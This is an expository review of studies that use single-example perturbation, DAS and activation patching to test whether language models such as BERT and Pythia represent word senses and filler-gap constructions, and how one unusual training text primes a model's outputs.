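Human ratings would allow a better test of graded relatedness. For *RAW-C*, Trott and Bergen (2021) asked people to rate from 0 to 4 how related a word's uses were in pairs of sentences. The median rating was 4 for the same sense, 2 for different but related senses, such as lamb the animal and lamb the meat, and 0 for unrelated senses. Cosine distances from BERT and ELMo distinguished same-sense pairs from different-sense pairs, but hardly distinguished related senses from unrelated ones. If transfer followed the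 human ratings, perturbation would have an advantage over cosine that clusterability does not measure.

The matrix for "chair", which can mean a seat or a person who leads something, revealed some labeling errors in the data. Three sentences at the edge of the matrix did not fit the pattern of their group, and Rozner and Shain report that these sentences are mislabeled. Training a probe on those labels would have pushed it to reproduce the errors, whereas perturbation uses the labels only for scoring, so the errors stand out. Someone still has to read the sentences, because an odd row could also be the model's mistake.

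### A general rise in "glam"

Training a model to write "glam" may make it more likely to write "glam" everywhere. This is a bigger concern here than in the suffix experiment because the training and test items have the same target words.

A general rise in scores, however, cannot produce high clusterability. A rise of 3 in every score leaves their order unchanged. The rise may also be uneven, because some test sentences shift easily whatever the training sentence. But a company sentence of this kind will score high after training on either fruit or company sentences, which does not help to separate the two senses. Only a shift that depends on how the training and test sentences are related can separate them.

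The size of the general rise still matters because the perturbation definition requires the corruption to leave everything else mostly unchanged. The training in this experiment was strong. Rozner and Shain cap the colours in their ModernBERT-large matrices at 15 so that the diagonal doesn't obscure the other scores. A score of 15 means that the odds of "glam" in the trained sentence have risen more than three-million-fold. They checked the training's effect on ordinary text only in the filler-gap experiment. A simple check here would be to hide an unrelated noun, such as "table", and measure how much more likely "glam" has become in its place.

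### Sense or topic

A more serious objection is that sentences using a word in the same sense also tend to share a topic. Sentences about the fruit mention juice and orchards, and those about the company mention phones and software. If the model learned to write "glam" for "apple" whenever the text is about food, it would separate the two senses without representing them as senses of a word.

In this data set, the topic of a sentence is usually enough to identify a noun's sense. Loureiro and colleagues trained a simple classifier that averages one fixed vector per word and ignores word order. With vectors pre-trained on web text, it labelled 93.8% of the test sentences correctly, against 95.8% for a method that compares BERT-large's hidden states and 66.5% for always choosing the most common sense. The classifier did worse on rare senses. When every sense counts equally, as in the perturbation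 experiment, it scored 84.9 out of 100 and BERT-large scored 96.4. This suggests that BERT's hidden states contain information about a noun's sense beyond what the classifier gets from a list of the words in the sentence.

The results from untrained models answer part of the objection. These models respond to shared words, so their clusterability should be well above chance if shared words were enough to separate the senses. It is at most 0.563. However, this control cannot rule out topical similarity that a trained model has learned. Two sentences about fruit may share no informative word, for example if one mentions an orchard and the other cider, and only a trained model can connect them.

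Hiding the noun makes the objection stronger. *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets* (2021) masks the target word to check whether a word-meaning test can be solved from context alone, and treats a high score as a sign of bias. *AM2iCo* (2021) reports that context alone was enough for high performance on earlier data sets of this kind. The perturbation experiment masks the noun as standard procedure, so the model never reads the ambiguous word in the sentence and only has to predict it.

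To separate sense from topic, an experimenter could vary them independently. Consider these three sentences:

- "The fisherman opened an account at the bank."
- "The novelist opened an account at the bank."
- "The fisherman fell asleep on the bank."

The first two sentences share a sense, and the first and third share a topic. Since "opened an account" introduces its own topic, a test would need many such sets with varied wording. If training on the first sentence usually shifted the second more than the third, even when the third was closer in topic to the first, sense would explain the result better than topic.

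Some existing data sets would help. In *RAW-C*, most sentences for a word differ only in the word before it, as in "He saw a furry bat" and "He saw a wooden bat". Another data set, "Fool Me If You Can", includes sentences with adjectives that suggest the opposite sense and natural sentences whose context contradicts the expected meaning, according to *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (2026).

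A second control would keep the topic and change the noun. *AM2iCo* builds difficult items in a similar way, by choosing a related word in the same context as the new target. After training on "apple" in a fruit sentence, one would hide "pear" in another fruit sentence and measure how much the probability of "glam" rises there. If it rose as much as it does in place of "apple", the model would have learned something about fruit sentences in general. This comparison should use only the rise in "glam", because the training directly lowers the probability of "apple" but not of "pear".

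The existing data allow a rougher check with the noun "bass", whose three senses (a guitar, a singing voice and a double bass) all belong to music. Differences in broad topic would not easily explain good separation of these senses, so the score for "bass" is more informative than the average over all 20 nouns.

### Word senses in other encoder models

Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, studied the same question in encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, without fine-tuning. For each sense of a word, they averaged the word's hidden states over labelled sentences. They then assigned the word in each new sentence to the sense whose average had the highest cosine similarity to its hidden state.

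The best layers scored around 90 out of 100 on example sentences from the Oxford Dictionary of English, but only around 70 on SemCor, a corpus hand-labelled with WordNet senses. RoBERTa-base, which Rozner and Shain also tested, scored 87.7 and 69.7. Both studies show that such models distinguish word senses. The perturbation results also show that this distinction, or something correlated with it, affects how the models learn.

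Some models score much higher at some layers than at others. DeBERTa-v3 scored 90.5 on the dictionary at its seventh layer and 75.9 at its last, so last-layer cosine can be a weak baseline.

The gap between the dictionary and SemCor is relevant to the topic objection. Teglia and colleagues found that words had about the same number of senses in both (2.93 and 2.82 on average), and that the gap remained with five examples per sense. They attribute the gap mainly to the sentences themselves. At DeBERTa-v3's seventh layer, the average similarity in the dictionary was 69 within a sense and 18 between senses of the same word, where identical directions score 100. In SemCor, the figures were 61 and 48.

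The same model therefore appears to distinguish word senses much better when the sentences for each sense are alike and differ from those for other senses. Wikipedia sentences that link to the same page may be alike in this way too. If so, ModernBERT-large's 0.871 depends partly on these sentences and might be lower on SemCor.

### Models that read only from left to right

The test as built does not work for most word senses in next-word models, because the clue to the sense often comes after the noun. Training such a model to fill the blank in "A ___ quacks" would only affect what it predicts after "A" in general.

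Methods that use hidden states have the same difficulty. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) includes the pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". A left-to-right model computes the same hidden state at "bank" in both, because the sentences differ only after that word.

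This is a limitation of the test, not of the models. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, found that large language models can explain a word's meaning in context with up to 98% accuracy. Scott and colleagues compared ambiguous words in different contexts in three left-to-right models. The hidden states differed most in the middle layers and became more alike in the late layers, where the models' predictions differed most. This is a reason to measure predictions, as perturbation does, and not just the similarity of late hidden states.

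Sentences in which the clue comes before the noun avoid this limitation. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) tested the Pythia models this way, with nouns from *RAW-C* in sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". Cosine distances between the hidden states explained 15% of the variation in human relatedness ratings in the smallest model and about 60% in the model with 6.9 billion weights.

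The same sentences should work for perturbation. An experimenter could train Pythia to continue "She liked the marinated" with "glam" instead of "lamb", then test how it continues "She liked the friendly". All the context comes before the noun, as the existing implementation requires, and the sentences differ only in the adjective, which limits differences in topic.

Rozner and Shain suggest adapting echo embeddings, a technique that gives the model the same text twice so that it can use the whole sentence when processing the second copy. Testing next-word models directly matters because they may separate senses less sharply. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found stronger separation in BERT and ELECTRA, which read in both directions, than in GPT-2.

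## Whether different filler-gap constructions share a representation

The third experiment tests whether a model has one representation for several filler-gap constructions or a separate one for each. In these constructions, the clue to the gap comes before the gap, so Rozner and Shain could use Pythia 1.4B, a model that predicts each word from the words before it. For example, "I know who the man liked" can end after "liked" because we understand "who" as the object. Rozner and Shain train the model to continue this sentence with "him", then check whether its predictions for other sentences with gaps change in the same way.

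### Seven constructions and a disagreement

In linguistics, the filler is the phrase that we interpret as if it were in the gap. The sentences come from a dataset by Boguraev and colleagues, which matches each sentence containing a gap with a nearly identical one that has no gap.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Next word with / without a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question ("know") | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | full stop / him |
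| Embedded question ("wonder") | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | full stop / him |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | question mark / him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | was / him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | full stop / the (boy) |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | was / it |
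| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | full stop / the (boy) |

Linguists largely agree that these constructions have something in common, but they disagree about how much. One tradition describes them all as movement, in which the filler starts out after the verb and moves to the front. This suggests a single mechanism behind all seven. Other theories link the filler to the gap without movement. The constructions also differ from one another. Main-clause questions need "did" before the subject, relative clauses attach to a noun, and speakers use clefts and topicalization to highlight a phrase. A linguist who gives these differences more weight may see seven distinct but similar patterns.

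Whether filler-gap constructions share a representation affects how much evidence a learner needs. In a corpus of 16,622 English sentences from the web, Boguraev and colleagues counted 504 relative clauses and 308 embedded questions, but only six pseudo-clefts and six topicalizations. A learner that could apply its knowledge of questions to topicalization would need few examples of topicalization.

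Earlier studies of language models gave mixed evidence that filler-gap constructions share a representation. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, found that models could tell grammatical from ungrammatical filler-gap sentences but relied on superficial properties of the input. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that small models trained on about as much text as a child encounters learned these constructions only partially and often failed to generalise. The priming study by Prasad and colleagues gave more support for sharing, because training on one kind of relative clause helped a little more with other kinds than with sentences that had no gap.

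### A direction that works for a new construction

Boguraev and colleagues looked for shared representations using DAS, which learns a direction in the hidden states such that replacing the component along it changes the output. If a direction learned from questions also makes a model treat a gapless cleft as though it had a gap, the two constructions seem to share a representation. They learned a separate direction at every layer and at each position from the filler onwards, using 200 sentences, each paired with a gapless version. They tested three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights.

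The dataset has four versions of each construction. The filler is either a person ("who") or a thing ("what"), and the gap is either in the same clause as the filler or in a clause embedded in it, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The test for sharing was to train directions on six constructions and test them on the seventh.

At the verb, the effect was almost as large for the construction left out of training as for those in the training set. The regression for the 1.4-billion-weight model implies average effects of about 10.8 and 11.5 log-odds, respectively, when training and testing used the same kind of filler. When training used people and testing used things, or the reverse, the effects were about 6.8 and 7.1. Changing "who" to "what" therefore reduced the effect more than changing the construction did, although this difference is irrelevant in the usual grammatical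 accounts. At the filler itself, the construction mattered more, with effects of about 2.0 for the left-out construction and 4.0 for those in the training set when the fillers matched.

The verb is the last word before the prediction, so a direction there might encode little more than the fact that a full stop comes next. Boguraev and colleagues included two controls, and the directions had significantly less effect on both.

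- The agreement control tests whether the model continues "The boy that the man liked" with "is" or "are". This sentence does contain a gap, but both verbs can follow it, so a direction that controls gaps has no reason to affect the choice.
- The transitivity control compares "Once some man ran", which can end there, with "Today that boy liked", which needs an object. Neither has a gap, but the next words are a full stop and "him", as in an embedded question.

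The transitivity control is the more useful one at the verb, because it shows that the direction does more than make a full stop likely. It provides little evidence about earlier positions, where its two sentences do not differ in any relevant way, so a swap could hardly have an effect.

Boguraev and colleagues also mapped which constructions transfer to which. Rare constructions tended to receive more transfer from others, and frequent ones tended, more weakly, to transfer more to others. They propose that models learn robust mechanisms for the frequent constructions and reuse them for rare ones that are linguistically similar. Topicalization received little transfer despite being rare, and relative clauses transferred little to others despite being the most frequent. They attribute these exceptions to both constructions being unlike the rest. With only seven constructions, two of which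 share a frequency count, almost any explanation of the exceptions would fit the data.

### When constructions end in the same words

Rozner and Shain point out that the map of transfer between constructions could partly reflect which constructions end in the same words. A direction that makes a full stop more likely will seem to transfer from embedded questions to clefts, because a full stop is expected at the end of both. It may seem to transfer less to relative clauses, where the expected word is "was".

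They measure the overlap between two conditions $i$ and $j$ as

$$S(i,j) = \frac{\sum_{w} \min\big(C_i(w),\, C_j(w)\big)}{\max(T_i,\, T_j)}$$

where $C_i(w)$ is the number of times word $w$ appears as a completion in condition $i$, and $T_i$ is the total number of completions in that condition. Suppose one construction has ten completions, all full stops, and another has six full stops and four commas (invented numbers). The overlap is 6/10, or 0.6. It would be 0 with a construction that always continues with "was".

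The overlap in completions varies greatly between constructions. The agreement control shares none of the completions that follow a gap with relative clauses or pseudo-clefts, and almost none with the other constructions. Low transfer to this control is therefore weak evidence that the direction is specific to gaps.

Overlap in completions cannot explain the whole pattern of transfer, however. Boguraev and colleagues found particularly strong transfer into pseudo-clefts, even though the typical word after a pseudo-cleft's gap is "was" and the questions that most resemble pseudo-clefts end in punctuation. Their transitivity control also matches the completions of embedded questions. Overlap weakens their ranking of constructions more than their claim that the constructions share something.

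### The sentence that differs by one word

Rozner and Shain repeated the study with single-example perturbation. They used 34 conditions, made up of seven constructions in four versions each and six controls. For each condition, they trained on five sentences, one at a time, and tested each perturbed model on 25 sentences from every condition, which gave about 145,000 scores. The wrong continuation was always the one that would be right without the gap, or its equivalent in the controls, as in "The boy that the man liked are" and "Once some man ran him".

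They dealt with overlap in two ways. First, the test sentences never used the same continuations as the training sentence. Second, they scored every test sentence together with its gapless partner and subtracted the partner's score. For example, after training the model to continue "I know who the man liked" with "him" instead of a full stop, they measured how far the odds of "it" against "was" had risen in two sentences:

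- "Who the man liked", which has a gap
- "That the man liked", which does not

If training had only made pronouns more likely after "the man liked", it should affect both scores about equally, and the baselined transfer (the first score minus the second) would be close to zero. DAS cannot hold out the gapless sentence as a baseline, because it trains on both sentences.

Here are the average increases in transfer from the untrained model to the fully trained one, in log-odds.

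| Trained on | Tested on | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with gaps | Sentences with gaps | 1.55 |
| Sentences with gaps | Their gapless partners | 0.65 |
| Sentences with gaps | Agreement and transitivity controls | 0.21 |
| Agreement and transitivity controls | Sentences with gaps | 0.36 |
| Agreement and transitivity controls | Gapless partners | 0.20 |

In the trained model, transfer to sentences with gaps exceeds transfer to their gapless partners by 0.90, a factor of about 2.5 in the odds. It exceeds transfer to the other two controls by 1.18, a factor of about 3.3. This second margin doesn't quite match the table, which gives 1.55 − 0.21 = 1.34 if the untrained model shows no transfer anywhere, as Rozner and Shain report. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, but it is another reason to rely on the 0.90.

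The main reason is that they tuned the training settings to separate filler-gap sentences from the agreement and transitivity controls, which may have widened the margin of 1.18. They did not use the gapless partners in the tuning.

The 0.65 means that about two fifths of the apparent transfer between sentences with gaps also reaches sentences without them, so a study without this control would have considerably overstated how much the constructions share.

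### What the untrained model adds here

The untrained Pythia model shows almost no transfer, with baselined transfer of at most 0.016 in every grouping by filler or clause type. This is weaker evidence than the corresponding result for the suffix "-er", where an effect of shared tokens showed that the training could change a random network. Here the untrained model responds to nothing, perhaps because the training and test continuations always differ, or because the training was too weak for a network with random weights.

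The 13 versions of Pythia that Rozner and Shain tested, saved from step 0 to step 143,000 of training, are more useful. By step 512 the model shows clear transfer, but about as much to the gapless partners as to the sentences with gaps. Transfer is especially strong between relative clauses and pseudo-clefts, which share completions. By step 2,000 there is a visible difference between transfer to sentences with gaps and transfer to their gapless partners, and by step 5,000 transfer to the transitivity control has mostly vanished.

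The model at step 512 is a good control because the perturbation clearly affects it. If shared words and completions were enough to produce the final pattern, we would expect this model to show at least some of it. The model responds to those similarities but barely distinguishes "who" from "that", so the distinction must come from something it learns later.

### What the model might have learned instead

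Kodner and Gupta's n-gram models, which passed most of the earlier priming test, predicted each word from only the three before it. In both "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked", those words are "the man liked". Such a model would make the same predictions after both, so its baselined transfer would be zero. The minimal control therefore rules out this kind of model as an explanation for nonzero transfer.

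Alternatively, the corruption might spread to every place where an object would be wrong, whether or not there is a gap. The gapless partners all need an object, so they cannot rule this out. In the transitivity control, "Once some man ran" has no gap but still cannot continue with "him". Transfer to this control is low, which suggests that the change is specific to something about gaps.

The most serious remaining alternative is the word "who". Training on "I know who the man liked" might change the effect of "who" on later predictions. This would affect "Who the man liked" but not "That the man liked", and subtracting the partner's score would not remove it. The strongest baselined transfers are consistent with this explanation. Only five of the 42 one-way pairings of different constructions exceed 1.1:

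- from main-clause questions to pseudo-clefts (1.5), and back (1.3)
- from "wonder" questions to pseudo-clefts (1.3)
- between "know" and "wonder" questions, in both directions (1.2 each)

All of these have "who" or "what" as the filler. Topicalization, which has neither, shows the lowest transfer in both directions. Relative clauses also use "who", but none of their pairings is on the list, so sharing the word is not enough for strong transfer.

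The type of filler provides a better test. Animate questions use "who" and inanimate questions use "what", so a pair with one of each does not share a question word. The next table shows the average baselined transfer in the trained model.

| Training and test sentences | Baselined transfer |
|---|---|
| Both fillers are people | 1.36 |
| Both fillers are things | 1.04 |
| One person, one thing | 0.77 |
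| Both gaps are in a further clause | 1.36 |
| Neither gap is in a further clause | 1.12 |
| Only one gap is in a further clause | 0.69 |

When the fillers are of different types, transfer is 0.42 lower on average, but nearly two thirds of it remains, so sharing a particular word does not fully explain it. However, "who" and "what" are similar words, and the model may have learned a single rule for both. About one in seven of the pairs in these averages are from the same construction, so transfer between different constructions is probably somewhat lower.

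A model could learn that "who" or "what" makes an object less likely after a later verb, without representing syntactic structure such as which clause the gap belongs to. A stricter control would keep "who" but make it the subject of an earlier verb, as in "I know who said that the man liked", where "liked" still needs an object. If training on "I know who the man liked" affected this sentence much less than one with a real gap, the presence of "who" alone would not explain the transfer.

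Rozner and Shain did not test such sentences, nor a trained model known to lack syntax. The version from step 512 is the closest to such a model, but after that step the model learns many things at once, including associations between distant words. Strong transfer between clefts and topicalization would be the clearest evidence against the rule about question words, because the fillers of both constructions in this dataset are ordinary noun phrases.

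### Gaps in further clauses

The last three rows of the table concern a result that surprised Boguraev and colleagues. Directions learned from shorter sentences like "I know who the man liked" had little effect at several positions in longer ones like "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", although many theories treat the two as instances of the same dependency. The team concluded that Pythia uses different mechanisms for main and embedded clauses.

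Perturbation gives an average baselined transfer of 0.69 between the two kinds of sentence, which roughly doubles the odds. This is a little more than half the transfer between sentences of the same kind. Rozner and Shain take it as evidence that the two kinds partly share a representation.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Boguraev and colleagues measured the effect at each word. It fell at "said", where the longer sentence first departs from the shorter one, then rose again and was clearly above the controls by the final verb. Perturbation measures only the prediction after that verb. Both methods therefore show sharing where the gap occurs, and DAS also shows weaker sharing at some earlier words. Plausibly, the model tracks an open gap differently while processing "the nurse said that", but uses similar information once it reaches a verb that lacks an object.

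### Damage to the model and cost

A perturbation that damaged the model's grammar in general could also have affected many sentences. Rozner and Shain measured perplexity on about 10,000 words from Wikipedia and found that it rose only from 23.58 to 23.60. That rules out widespread damage, but it doesn't show that the damage to grammar was small, because filler-gap constructions are fairly rare in ordinary text and each affects only a few predictions. The scores for the gapless partners and the two controls are better evidence of selectivity.

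The experiment also takes little compute. A full set of perturbations for one version of Pythia 1.4B takes 15 minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU), or about 30 minutes if the gapless partners are also scored. All 13 versions took about seven hours. Boguraev and colleagues needed about 262 hours on two GPUs for one model.

Only about 12 of those hours went into training the directions. The other 250 went into testing them at every layer and position, which maps where in the model each direction works. Perturbation does not produce such a map, so the two compute times cover different work. Perturbation is clearly more practical for following a construction through training, where the same test has to be repeated many times.

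Rozner and Shain did not rerun DAS under their stricter conditions, so their results do not show how much of the earlier finding would hold. An experimenter could at least test DAS directions on completions absent from training.

### Later tests of DAS

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, came close to doing this. They built new sentences for the same seven constructions, with several fillers and several possible next words for each. In Pythia 1B, they trained DAS on one set of words and sentence templates and tested it on another. The directions it found did not generalise to the new sentences, which suggests they partly reflected features of the training set. Since the words and the templates changed together, it isn't clear which caused the failure.

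They compared DAS with activation patching, which replaces the whole output of one component with its output from the partner sentence. Patching involves no training, so it cannot overfit, and its results were much the same for both sets of sentences. In all seven constructions, the same few attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, had large effects. The most important were two heads in layer 7 and one in layer 9, counting from zero. They also stood out in 20 sentences from a natural corpus, but not in a control task in which the model matched capital cities with countries.

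The common attention head is independent evidence that filler-gap constructions share a representation, and it shows where in the model the sharing occurs, which perturbation does not. But it does not prove that the representation is shared, since the head could carry different information in questions and in clefts. Perturbation is more informative on that point because it tests whether a change learned from one construction alters predictions in another. The two methods would complement each other if applied to the same model.

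Kumon and Yanaka also patched versions of Pythia 1B from different stages of training. For embedded questions, the effects had nearly reached their final size by step 4,000, around the time when perturbation clearly separates sentences with gaps from their partners in the slightly larger Pythia 1.4B. For pseudo-clefts, which are much rarer, the effects were still below their final size at step 10,000. The model seems to learn to use the same mechanism for both constructions, but at different speeds.

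Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, applied DAS to main-clause questions and topicalization in a smaller model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by age 12. The table gives the largest effect across layers after all 100 million words.

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
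| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Transfer between questions and topicalized sentences is substantial but clearly weaker than transfer within each construction. The questions end in a question mark and the topicalized sentences in a full stop, so identical completions cannot easily explain the transfer. Both endings are punctuation, however, and Desai and Nair acknowledge that this could confound the results. The effects were weak after 10 million words of training (about 3) and close to zero after one million (0.8), although DAS has produced large effects in untrained models elsewhere.

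They had expected more transfer from the common construction to the rare one, as the map by Boguraev and colleagues suggests, but found more in the other direction. The asymmetry disappeared with further training. Whatever the method, researchers probably need better evidence before claiming which construction supports which.

In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) added a control to DAS. For each direction, they trained a second direction on the same sentences with the labels reversed, then subtracted its effect from that of the first. This removes some of the effect that DAS can achieve regardless of what the model has learned, but it does not correct for overlapping completions.

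One study examined sentences in which grammar restricts gaps. People generally accept "I know what he looked down and saw" but find "I know what he hates art and loves" much worse. Across 25 models, the strength of a model's preference for a gap correlated with human ratings at 0.54 to 0.80. In the three models examined more closely, swaps along directions learned from ordinary embedded questions had more effect on sentences where the model accepted a gap more readily. This suggests that the models process the acceptable sentences with the ordinary filler-gap mechanism and that something blocks it in the others. Part of the correlation between a swap's effect and the model's acceptance of a gap may follow from the measure, because a swap has less to change when the model makes similar predictions for both sentences of a pair.

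These sentences would also be a demanding test for perturbation. They all contain "what" and a verb without its object, so a rule based on question words would spread the corruption to all of them about equally. If the corruption spread mainly to the acceptable ones, the model would have to be tracking whether the grammar allows a gap.

The shared mechanism may also extend beyond filler-gap constructions. Kumon and Yanaka strengthened the three heads in Pythia 1B and tested the model on BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Accuracy generally rose for sentences with gaps, but also for several other phenomena, including agreement between a verb and a distant subject. They suggest that the heads may handle hierarchical structure more generally. Some grammatical phenomena have no such shared mechanism. For words like "any" and "ever", which need a context such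 as a negation or a question, the important components varied from one construction to another.

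## One strange text inserted into a larger model

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, made a measurement much like single-example perturbation, but to study how one new text contaminates what a language model already knows. They trained models on one odd text at a time and checked where its keyword turned up afterwards. How much the keyword spread depended on how improbable the text was under the model before training, which complicates using transfer to measure what two sentences share.

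### Twelve keywords in 1,320 texts

Sun and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 110 texts for each of 12 keywords in four themes: colours, places, jobs and foods. The texts range from true facts through invented stories and falsehoods to scrambled words. One text about hurricanes ends with the claim that "the feeling of joy is most often associated with the color vermilion".

Each training run used a single text, which replaced one of the eight items in each of 20 successive batches of instruction data or 40 of Wikipedia text. The models were Gemma 2B, Llama 7B and two sizes of PaLM-2. Llama 7B has five times as many weights as the Pythia 1.4B model that Rozner and Shain used. The training was also much heavier, with a learning rate 50 times the one they used for Pythia.

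Each theme has its own test beginnings, such as "The color of polluted water is". With $p$ for the model's probabilities before training, $\tilde{p}$ for those after it, $k$ for the keyword, $c$ for the text before the keyword and $t$ for a test beginning, the two scores are

$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\tilde{p}(k \mid c)}{p(k \mid c)} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{prime}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t}\left[\frac{\tilde{p}(k \mid t)}{p(k \mid t)}\right]$$

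The memorisation score measures how much more likely the keyword has become in its own text. The priming score measures the same thing for the test beginnings, so it corresponds to transfer. Unlike the log-odds score, it doesn't compare the keyword with an original word. It also averages the ratios before taking a logarithm, which gives extreme cases a lot of weight. If "vermilion" became 1,000 times as likely after one of ten beginnings and stayed equally likely after the other nine, the average ratio would be about 101. Averaging the logarithms instead would give a typical increase of only a factor of two.

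### Where "vermilion" turned up

After training on the hurricane text, the model used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water, which it described as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The model had become more inclined to say "vermilion" when naming a colour. It had not inferred the water's colour from what it learned, because nothing in the text connects joy with water.

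The spread was much weaker, but still present, when Sun and colleagues tested the keyword on beginnings from another theme, such as countries or jobs. Under the perturbation definition, this suggests that the model has something like a category of colours. But the word "color" appears in both the hurricane text and the test beginnings, and a shared word alone can make a change spread. Sun and colleagues were not testing for representation and ran no untrained models, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

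Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the typical pattern of priming in PaLM-2. When two texts with different themes were used in training at once, each caused about as much priming as a text used alone.

### Surprise predicts the spread

Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements taken before training, including the length of the text, its readability and the model's average loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave to the keyword in the text. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, training usually caused priming, and above that it caused very little. The pattern held for every model family they tested.

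Some relation of this kind follows from arithmetic for the memorisation score, because a keyword with a probability of 1 in 10 can become at most ten times as likely, while one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can become up to 100,000 times as likely. The priming score avoids this problem because all 110 texts for a keyword share the same test beginnings, and so the same starting probabilities. The relationship also appears among the texts for a single keyword, so differences in rarity between keywords don't explain it.

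Texts with an improbable keyword also tend to be odd in other ways. Sun and colleagues therefore took the four texts per keyword that caused the most priming and rewrote them to make the keyword easier to predict. For example, they changed a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion to describe a "bright red-orange color" before naming it. This "stepping-stone" method reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts.

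Part of that drop could be regression to the mean, since texts chosen for extremely high scores usually score lower the second time. But plain rewrites of the same texts reduced priming less, so the stepping stones probably had their own effect. A bigger problem is that the score counts only the keyword, and the rewritten text may have made the model say "red-orange" in the wrong places instead.

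The second remedy was to undo the largest 8% of the weight changes after training. This reduced priming by a median of 96% in PaLM-2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama, while memorisation stayed largely intact. The model started from the same weights in both cases, so this is further evidence that transfer depends on the training method as well as the model.

### Why surprise might matter, and whether it matters here

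Ren and Sutherland's formula separates two factors that affect transfer. The first is the loss's push on the trained sentence, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes as providing the "energy and direction" of the change. The second is how far that push carries over to the test sentence, and only this factor depends on what the two sentences share.

Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the push on the raw score of a target word with probability $p$ is $1-p$. The push is 0.9 for a word with a probability of 1 in 10 and 0.999 for a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the much more surprising word gets only a slightly stronger push at the first step. Surprise could matter more over many steps, because the push fades as the model learns the word, and a very unlikely word takes longer to learn.

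This explanation implies that priming should grow along with memorisation. Sun and colleagues found that it did over the first five steps in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma. They conclude that the mechanism is still unknown.

Unlike Sun and colleagues' loss, Rozner and Shain's exerts the same push for single-token words however unlikely the altered word is, and that push doesn't fade during training. Their results may therefore depend less on surprise. Surprise could still matter, for example if the weights have larger gradients in sentences where the model assigns the original word a very high probability. A simple check would be to correlate each row's average in their matrices with the log-odds before training.

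Two other papers link surprising training text to forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies "confident conflicts", training words to which a model assigns low probability while confidently predicting something else, as a primary source of forgetting. Training on "glam" where the model confidently predicts "duck" is an example. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) found that teaching GPT-2 models facts that contradicted earlier ones badly damaged their memory of unrelated facts, although the experiments taught 10 to 1,000 facts at once.

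### Which comparisons are safe

Scores within one row of a transfer matrix can be compared directly because they all come from the same edit. If training on one sentence about the animal duck shifts another animal sentence by 2 and a food sentence by 0.5, the difference cannot be due to the strength of the edit. Comparing scores between rows is harder, because an edit that shifts every sentence half as much as another may be weaker, or it may have less in common with the test sentences.

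Clusterability mixes the two kinds of comparison, because Rozner and Shain pool the scores from all the edits before comparing them. Here is an invented example with one strong and one weak edit.

| Edit | Same-class score | Different-class score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 1 | 0.5 |

Within each row, the same-class score is higher, so a clusterability computed row by row would be 1. Pooling also compares the weak edit's same-class score of 1 with the strong edit's different-class score of 2. The same-class score is lower in that comparison, so the pooled value is only 0.75. The difference in strength between the edits hides some of the structure.

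Edits with unequal overall effects can also create false structure if the classes differ in size. Suppose one class has four sentences whose edits shift everything by 2, and another has two sentences whose edits shift everything by 1. The edits do not distinguish the classes, but the larger class supplies most of the same-class scores, so clusterability is 0.68 if ties count as half. Rozner and Shain's reweighting brings it back to 0.5.

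Differences in edit strength can therefore bias the whole-matrix score, but mostly downward, so surprise is unlikely to have produced the high values for suffixes and word senses. It could still distort comparisons between nouns, between models, or between perturbation and cosine similarity, which avoids this bias because it involves no edits.

Averages are easier to distort than ranks. If one class has stronger edits and its sentences are also easier to shift, average transfer within classes can exceed average transfer between them even when the model treats the classes alike. This cannot explain the suffix result, where average transfer between classes was close to zero, because strong edits that worked regardless of class would have shifted the other class too.

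The baselined transfer in the filler-gap experiment is the difference between two scores from the same edit, so the edit's strength affects its size but not its sign. An edit twice as strong would double the difference even if the sentences had no more in common. Topicalization's low transfer to other constructions might therefore only mean that its edits were weak. Its low transfer from other constructions is better evidence that it shares less with them, because the same edits shifted other constructions more.

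The same caution applies to models at different stages of training. A network with random weights assigns "him" and a full stop about the same probability after "I know who the man liked", so the wrong continuation doesn't conflict with anything it has learned. As Pythia learns the construction, the same edit becomes more surprising. This could explain some of the growth in transfer during training, but not why sentences with gaps shift more than their partners.

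### How to correct for the strength of an edit

The simplest correction is to compute clusterability separately for each row and then average the results. This needs no new training and removes any difference in strength that affects a whole row.

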